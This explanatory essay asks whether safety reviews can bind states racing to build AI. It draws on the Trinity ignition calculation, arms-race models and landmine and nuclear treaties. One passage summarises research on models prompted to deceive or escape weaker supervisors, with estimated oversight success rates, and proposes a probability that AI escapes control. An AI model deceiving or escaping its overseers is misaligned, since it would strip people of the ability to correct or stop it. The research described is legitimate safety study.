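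A margin of 1.6 is uncomfortably thin when the planet's survival is at stake, but no bomb of the time could come near that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, because the fastest fragments would escape a smaller one before heating it. By the report's estimate, heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The three physicists thought at most 1 per cent of it would, which raises the requirement to about 150,000 tonnes, compared with the kilogram or so that fissioned in the Trinity bomb.

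X-rays crossing a larger fireball would also cool it by hitting hot electrons and carrying off energy, an effect Bethe had raised at the Berkeley meeting. Konopinski and his colleagues expected this cooling to stop any reaction within a few hundred metres.

Their conclusion was still cautious. They wrote that a self-sustaining reaction was not "likely", but allowed a distant possibility that air could burn in some more complicated way. They also called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

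### What they knew before the test

LA-602 dates from 1946, the year after Trinity, so it can't have been the basis for clearing the test. The evidence for earlier work is mostly recollection, including Serber's account of 1942 and a 1991 interview with Bethe, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314. Bethe said that Teller had put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos and that the resulting papers settled it, but the quoted passage gives no date. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote soon after the war that "science and common sense" had ruled ignition out.

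The central argument, that the air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it, therefore almost certainly existed three years before the test. It is unclear how much of the detailed calculation existed by then, and Bethe's 1942 figures do not seem to have been published.

Wiescher and Langanke describe an accelerator built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the early 1950s to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, the experimenters were not told directly why the measurements were needed. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's team had assumed. If it had fused more readily, the measurements would have revealed the danger only years after Trinity.

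Some people at the test still had atmospheric ignition on their minds. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior overseers, wrote the next day that when the flash didn't fade, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled in his memoir that the physicist Enrico Fermi had offered bets the evening before on whether the bomb would ignite the air and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Groves was annoyed but later decided that Fermi had been trying to calm people's nerves.

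The bets are poor evidence of what Fermi believed, since nobody could have collected winnings if the world had ended. He may have had a more serious worry. Salisbury CND (2025), an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes a passage from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* saying that Fermi worried about "undiscovered phenomena" in such extreme heat.

### Three in a million

In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed the bomb must never be built unless the calculations gave a firm and reliable conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea, but he gave no numerical probability.

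The number appeared three years later, in an article by the novelist Pearl Buck for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. It is unclear how much of the interview took place, according to *Nautilus*, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word.

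Later writers disagree on the figure. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* gives one in three million, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high.

Bethe rejected all of this. When a physicist revived Buck's story in 1975, he replied in print: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan that before Trinity he had been completely certain, and had worried only that a part he had helped design might fail. Bethe was defending his own work decades later, but the calculation supports his main point, because it compares two rates and yields a ratio, not a probability. No known document from the time sets a threshold of three in a million or any other figure.

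A probability does come in once someone asks whether the calculation itself is right. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). In symbols,

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the safety argument. If a sound argument shows that disaster is impossible, the first term is zero, but the second remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the physicists had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having made a serious mistake, and that a mistake would have meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total risk would be one in a million, however certain Bethe felt.

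### The lithium that Los Alamos overlooked

Los Alamos did make a serious mistake about fusion nine years later. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15.

The designers relied on the fuel's lithium-6, which produces tritium, a fusion fuel, when it absorbs a neutron. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as practically inert. But fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium and left neutrons free to cause further reactions. Fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September.

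Exaggerating the known reactions does not protect against an unknown one. Konopinski and his colleagues did look for reactions they might have missed, such as nitrogen fusing with hydrogen from water vapour, and concluded that these would add little. Underestimating fusion energy by as much as the Bravo team did would have eliminated the margin of 1.6 at 10 MeV, but would have made no practical difference at temperatures a fission bomb could reach, where the margin was at least in the thousands.

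### Trinity as a release gate

The physicists worked under emergency pressure. For most of the war they believed they were racing Germany, and in July 1945 President Truman wanted a result in time for the Potsdam conference with Stalin and Churchill, which opened the day after the test. They were fortunate to ask the ignition question early, in the summer of 1942. The Los Alamos laboratory did not yet exist, so stopping then would have been far easier than three years later.

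The physicists who did the check were also competent, and they learned much more than a reviewer who only had to tick a box would have. Teller raised the danger, and Bethe, who had explained how fusion powers the sun, tried to refute the idea. Teller then helped write the report that contradicted his own fear.

As a gate, though, the review had large gaps. All the reviewers were building the bomb, and none had a veto like the one the Navy later gave its submarine certifiers. As far as the record shows, nobody wrote down in advance what result would stop the project. Only Compton's account, published 11 years after the test, indicates that a bad result would have stopped it. The physicists apparently finished the essential check before the test, but because the result favoured the project, we don't know whether they could have refused to go ahead. Trinity is therefore only a probable case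 of a safety check that stayed binding.

Self-interest may have protected the check better than any procedure did, since igniting the atmosphere would have killed the bomb's builders and their families too. They took less care over fallout, which mainly endangered others. The army had radiation monitors and evacuation plans ready for the Trinity test but did not warn nearby residents about fallout. Most harms from an AI model would likewise fall on people other than its developer.

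No one outside the project had a say either. The public heard little about the ignition question before Buck's article. In Germany, however, a version of the question reached Hitler. According to Nautilus, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no clear answer. Hitler was not pleased by the prospect, though he sometimes joked about it. Doubts about finishing a bomb in time, not this fear, kept the German project small.

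### The Compton constant

In 2025 Engels and colleagues proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They called the story behind the name apocryphal, but argued that better estimates of that probability would matter for policy, much as Compton's estimate supposedly mattered for Trinity.

Their own estimates come from games in which a weaker AI model supervises a stronger one that is trying to deceive or escape it. They gave the stronger model a lead of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, enough for a chess player to win about ten games in eleven. They estimated that even with the best arrangement of intermediate supervisors, oversight would succeed between 9.4 and 51.7 per cent of the time, depending on the game. They acknowledge that the games are simplified and that the models deceived because they were prompted to.

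The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that one co-author, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, had calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, and that he wanted companies to do such calculations before releasing all-powerful systems.

The constant describes a single attempt at control. If developers repeat the attempt at regular intervals τ, each with the same chance p of permanent failure, Engels and colleagues give the probability of still being in control after time t as

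P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

With p at 10 per cent and a new attempt every three months, this falls below one half in about 20 months. At three in a million, it would take more than 50,000 years. A risk that looks tolerable for one release can therefore be intolerable when repeated, which a government in a crisis might overlook if it thinks only about the next release.

The main objection is that nobody can calculate p for AI the way Bethe calculated whether the atmosphere would ignite. He knew what the atmosphere contained and how hot electrons radiate, and he could replace a missing measurement with a generous upper limit. No known law sets a comparable limit on what a model might do once it is smarter than its supervisors. Engels and colleagues cite experts whose views range from almost no risk to loss of control as the default outcome, and a success rate in a game doesn't show which of them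 is right.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) states the objection mathematically. No general procedure can predict the behaviour of every possible program, so none can certify every possible AI as safe. This result is weaker than it sounds because a reviewer has to judge only one model. The paper notes that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident for practical purposes, but it questions whether this confidence would carry over to a superintelligent system.

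Reviewers still lack the equivalent of LA-602. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses a proposed structure for arguing that monitoring and restrictions make a powerful, possibly misaligned model safe to deploy. The paper found that, as of October 2026, nobody had demonstrated a complete argument of this kind. OpenAI said the next month that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments for safety, but a company's own safety case has the same weakness as the wartime calculation, which was also written by the builders.

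Reviewers can still borrow the method of exaggerating the danger by assuming that every safeguard fails and every user is hostile, then testing whether the model can do serious harm. If it can't, they can approve it in an emergency without relying on its safeguards. The strongest models of 2026 would fail that test for hacking, the ability a government under cyberattack would most want. Reviewers would then have to depend on the safeguards, and nobody yet knows how to calculate a safety factor for those.

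## Whether any legal gate can bind a state in existential rivalry

The physicists who checked the Trinity bomb did the calculation by choice, and for most of the war they believed they were racing Germany. A sceptic would say that no law could have made their government wait for the result. Domestic law works because a court can order a company to stop and police can enforce the order, but no higher authority can do this to a state. The judges and legislators who might restrain its leaders fear the same enemy, and any penalty they could impose is small compared with conquest. A government that expects to be destroyed unless it gets a weapon first will therefore waive the rule if the law allows, reinterpret it if the law doesn't, and ignore it if reinterpretation fails. In the inequality for waiving a review, it would estimate the harm from a day's delay to be so high that even a three-day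 review looked too long.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of the weapon itself won't supply the restraint that law can't. In its model, players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is", because coming second is so damaging and the catastrophe would hit everyone. Suppose a government thinks an unreviewed AI system carries a 10 per cent risk of worldwide disaster, and that its rival will deploy one next month whatever happens. If the government holds back, the 10 per cent risk remains and the rival gains the advantage, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the government's decision. This reasoning is hard to fault if the rival really will deploy regardless, so a lot depends on whether anything can change the rival's choice.

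### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety rivals would give up. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

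Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is a fair definition of existential rivalry.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

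ε × s × e / µ = ε / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, teams take every precaution. With µ set at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | Existential rivalry (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

Both enmity and extra competitors make the race more dangerous. The race is safer when µ, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting, is higher. If µ is 2, even two existential rivals take every precaution. If µ is 1, the risk for two such rivals rises from 50 to 67 per cent when each learns its own capability, and stays there if each also learns the other's. But extra teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners and the winner of a large field is seldom weak.

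Nobody can measure e or µ for real governments, so the percentages are only illustrations. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all competitors equally. That assumption fits an AI that escapes everyone's control better than one that wrecks its owner's power grid. The model contains no laws, and each team chooses its safety level only once.

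Even so, the model's result is less bleak than the sceptic's. Two existential rivals keep half their precautions, because a disaster would destroy the prize they are racing for. Armstrong and his co-authors exclude cases where e is above 1, in which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

### A ban written for war

Unlike many laws, the Ottawa treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, makes clear that it applies even in a war of survival. Its parties promise never "under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, and they can't attach reservations. Under Article 20, a party may leave on six months' notice if it explains its reasons. But if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only after the conflict is over.

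Ukraine joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, in 2006. Russia never joined, and according to Human Rights Watch (2025) its forces have used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine since invading Ukraine in February 2022. On 29 June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree on leaving the treaty. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) quotes the ministry saying that Russia's mines had "created an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" and that the treaty restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence.

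A withdrawal would have had no effect until the war ended, which is probably why Ukraine announced a suspension instead, a step the treaty doesn't mention. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, reports that 299 members of parliament voted to suspend the treaty until Russia's aggression completely stops. The formal notice, which the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) reproduces, is one sentence long. It relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, and gives no reasons.

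Ukraine's draft law did give reasons. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state can sometimes leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. According to the draft, Ukraine joined the landmine ban relying on a 1994 memorandum in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and it could not have foreseen a Russian invasion.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for the ban, replies that Ukraine could have foreseen a war of some kind, and that "any circumstances" includes every war. It adds that Article 62 doesn't cover the outbreak of hostilities, because Article 73 excludes that subject from the Vienna Convention. The first argument is strong. The second removes the ground Ukraine cited, but according to the legal commentary Human Rights Watch quotes, states have historically treated war as a fundamental change of circumstances.

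*States Parties Affirm*, from Norwegian People's Aid, names Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the parties that formally objected. In December 2025 a meeting of all the parties affirmed that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. It called on Ukraine "to further engage" but imposed no penalty.

Ukraine has not changed its position on the Ottawa Convention. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* accuses it of "the most serious violations in the history of the Convention" for using, making and stockpiling mines, though it says Russia uses them on a far greater scale. As of August 2026, Ukraine had not formally given notice of withdrawal. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) calls Ukraine the first state to refuse the treaty's obligations during an ongoing armed conflict.

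Five of Russia's neighbours, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, left the Ottawa Treaty lawfully. None was at war, and each gave notice in 2025 and waited out the six-month notice period. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) dates the last exit, Poland's, to 20 February 2026. The treaty's bar on wartime withdrawal may have hastened these departures, because a country that expects an invasion has to leave before it starts. An AI law that forbade any exception in wartime could likewise lead a government that fears war to repeal it early.

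Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals don't explain that figure, because they took effect late in 2025 or after it ended.

### Exits for supreme interests

Nuclear treaties let a state leave if it thinks its survival is in danger. Under Article X of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events, but nobody else has to agree. Several American–Soviet arms treaties had similar clauses, and the United States used one in December 2001 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

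Such a notice period, along with a good deal of diplomacy, helped delay North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty by ten years but did not prevent it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, and talks with the United States led it to suspend the decision one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, claiming that it had already served the rest of the notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

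The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons follows the Ottawa approach. A party must give 12 months' notice to withdraw, and a party in an armed conflict can't leave until it is out of the conflict. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the rule has never bound a country that has these weapons.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, faced the underlying question in 1996, when the General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges answered that either would generally violate the laws of war. But they said they could not definitively conclude whether either would be lawful in extreme self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". They split seven to seven on the paragraph containing these conclusions, and the court's president broke the tie. Three of the judges voted against it because they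 thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every case.

The opinion is advisory, and the court did not grant permission by declining to decide. Still, a government defending an unreviewed AI deployment in a war of survival could point out that the world's highest court had left open whether using a far more destructive weapon would be lawful in such a war.

### The room that AI rules leave

The EU's AI Act leaves these decisions to governments from the start. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including by private contractors. The recital explaining the exclusion cites the EU treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

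The exclusion has limits. A system sold for both military and civilian use remains under the Act, and a military system comes under it if someone later uses it for ordinary policing. In a 2020 case about phone records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security, so a judge might ask whether a system's purpose was exclusively military. If it was, a defence ministry needs neither an emergency nor a waiver to be exempt from the Act, whereas someone has to request the Pentagon's waiver for urgent military need.

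Company policy has moved in the same direction. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In an emergency clause, the company added that it could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" if a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help to stop it. It would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

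The clause had a fairly narrow trigger and required a public justification, which few emergency clauses do. But Anthropic would have decided for itself whether the emergency existed. It had to consult governments, which had no power to refuse, and the clause set no end date.

Anthropic never invoked the clause, because it had already dropped the promise in response to ordinary competition. The company replaced its policy on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave further reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation,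 and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

In the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it can too. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, where the race model predicts the least safety. A revision in April 2026 added that Anthropic may pause in other cases, and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

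ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic put off the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also held back some releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and limited its own staff's use of one model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so apparently nothing obliged the company to wait. Its share price rose 15.9 per cent that day, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as ruinous, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

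This counts against the claim that no one in a race will ever slow down, but no government was demanding the model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slowing down, but also says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If a Chinese developer seemed about to catch up, a reader could use that sentence to revive the sceptic's argument and justify ending the delay.

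### When the untested system endangers its owner

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the sceptic's assumption that a state gives up some of its security by keeping a gate. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper replies that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments are theoretical, and their conclusions depend on how likely each side thinks a disaster is.

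During the Second World War, US Navy commanders paused to test the Mark 14 torpedo because they needed working weapons to win. The Navy had hardly tested the torpedo with live warheads before the war because each one cost so much. When submarine crews reported that it ran under its targets or failed to explode, the Navy's weapons bureau blamed them. In June 1942, officers in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net and found that they ran about ten feet too deep. Further tests in 1943 exposed a faulty firing pin.

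But they already had evidence that the torpedo was failing, and the failures hurt their own side at once. An AI system's defects could stay hidden for months, or could mainly harm people elsewhere. Landmines also endanger the country that lays them, since they can kill its farmers and children for decades. Norwegian People's Aid says that 80 to 90 per cent of mine victims have historically been civilians. Ukraine accepted that danger because the Russian army was already there. A gate is most likely to survive on self-interest alone if it tests for failures that would soon hurt the government using the model, such as an AI agent damaging that government's networks or ignoring its commander.

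### The price of breaking a rule

A law can also make evasion slower, more public and more difficult, even if it can't prevent it. Ukraine had to announce its suspension of the treaty publicly and defend a doubtful legal argument, and other governments put their objections on record. Ukraine still behaves in part like a member of the treaty. Mine Action Review reports that Ukraine's clearance of mined land increased substantially in 2025.

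Ukraine could withstand the objections, however, because many of the objecting governments also support it against Russia, and none was going to abandon an invaded country over landmines. The United States, which never joined the treaty, had agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. Even before the suspension, the law had not fully controlled what happened in the field. Human Rights Watch notes that Ukraine was investigating reports that its forces fired anti-personnel mines around Izium in 2022.

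Violations will be harder to detect with AI than with landmines, because deminers can dig up a mine and identify its type, but outsiders can't see a model running on a classified network. A government that secretly skipped its own gate would face no consequences unless someone leaked it. Laws that require notice to legislators, as the 2025 American law on autonomous weapons does, mean that at least a few people would know.

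### Limits on both sides

A rule that binds both rivals has an advantage over a domestic gate, because obeying it doesn't concede the race to the other side. Armstrong et al. mention such agreements but don't model them. Their equations can be extended to include a gate. Suppose A and B are existential rivals, µ is 1, neither knows its own capability, and any rival with a gate must take full precautions.

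| Who has a gate | A's safety | B's safety | A wins safely | B wins safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A only, and B doesn't react | 1 | 0.5 | 13% | 44% | 44% |
| A only, and B adjusts | 1 | 0.82 | 33% | 54% | 12% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If B doesn't know about A's gate or doesn't believe in it, A roughly halves its own chance of a safe victory. If B does believe in it, B can be more careful because A has slowed down, and A's chance of a safe victory rises from about 25 to about 33 per cent. So even a one-sided gate can benefit the state that adopts it, provided the rival can verify it. But A would finish first only about a third of the time instead of half, so a government that cared only about finishing first would refuse the gate. Both sides do best if both have gates.

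In the race model, rivals who learn about capabilities take more risks, so it would be safer if inspectors confirmed each side's precautions to the other without revealing how good its models are. That may not be possible, since test results usually reveal both.

Poison gas is the best wartime evidence for mutual limits. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war. Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol, and Japan used it against China. Neither victim could retaliate in kind. Britain and Germany both held large stocks, and neither used gas against the other's forces in the Second World War. Historians credit fear of retaliation, together with poor preparation and many officers' dislike of the weapon. The law alone wasn't enough, because in 1940 Britain planned to use gas on its own beaches if German troops landed, whether or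 not Germany had used it first.

Verified limits have worked between hostile states at peace. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. War had a more direct effect on New START, the two countries' last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia declared it suspended in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, though the treaty has no suspension clause. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but inspections stopped, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

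AI is harder to inspect than missiles. A model's weights fit on a few disks, and the same model can write a company's software and attack a power station. Large data centres are easier to find, so a first agreement might cover training and leave release for later. Governments are not close to an agreement on either. Amodei welcomes an incident hotline that the White House has set up with China, but it only lets the two governments share news of accidents and sets no limits on AI. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition kept a November conference from agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

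### Before a war and during one

Legal gates mostly cannot bind a state in open war. Ukraine found a way round a treaty whose wartime wording was about as clear as lawyers could make it, though it is only one case and an unusually sympathetic one. States have shown restraint in a war of survival, for example by not using gas, but there the enemy could punish a breach within days. No one could enforce an AI law in this way unless a rival could detect the unreviewed model and respond in kind.

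Peacetime rivalry, such as that between the United States and China, is different because a government has time to change the law and so seldom needs to break it. Poland and the Baltic states feared Russia enough to want mines, yet they gave notice, published their reasons and remained bound for the required six months. Before a war, the greater danger to an AI gate is therefore lawful repeal after a rival's breakthrough, perhaps with broad support.

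A notice period before such a repeal took effect would give the rival a chance to negotiate, as one did with North Korea in 1993, but it would also give the rival warning to prepare. If Congress announced that American developers could skip review starting in six months, Chinese officials would have that time to decide whether to keep their own precautions, and in the race model they would cut them.
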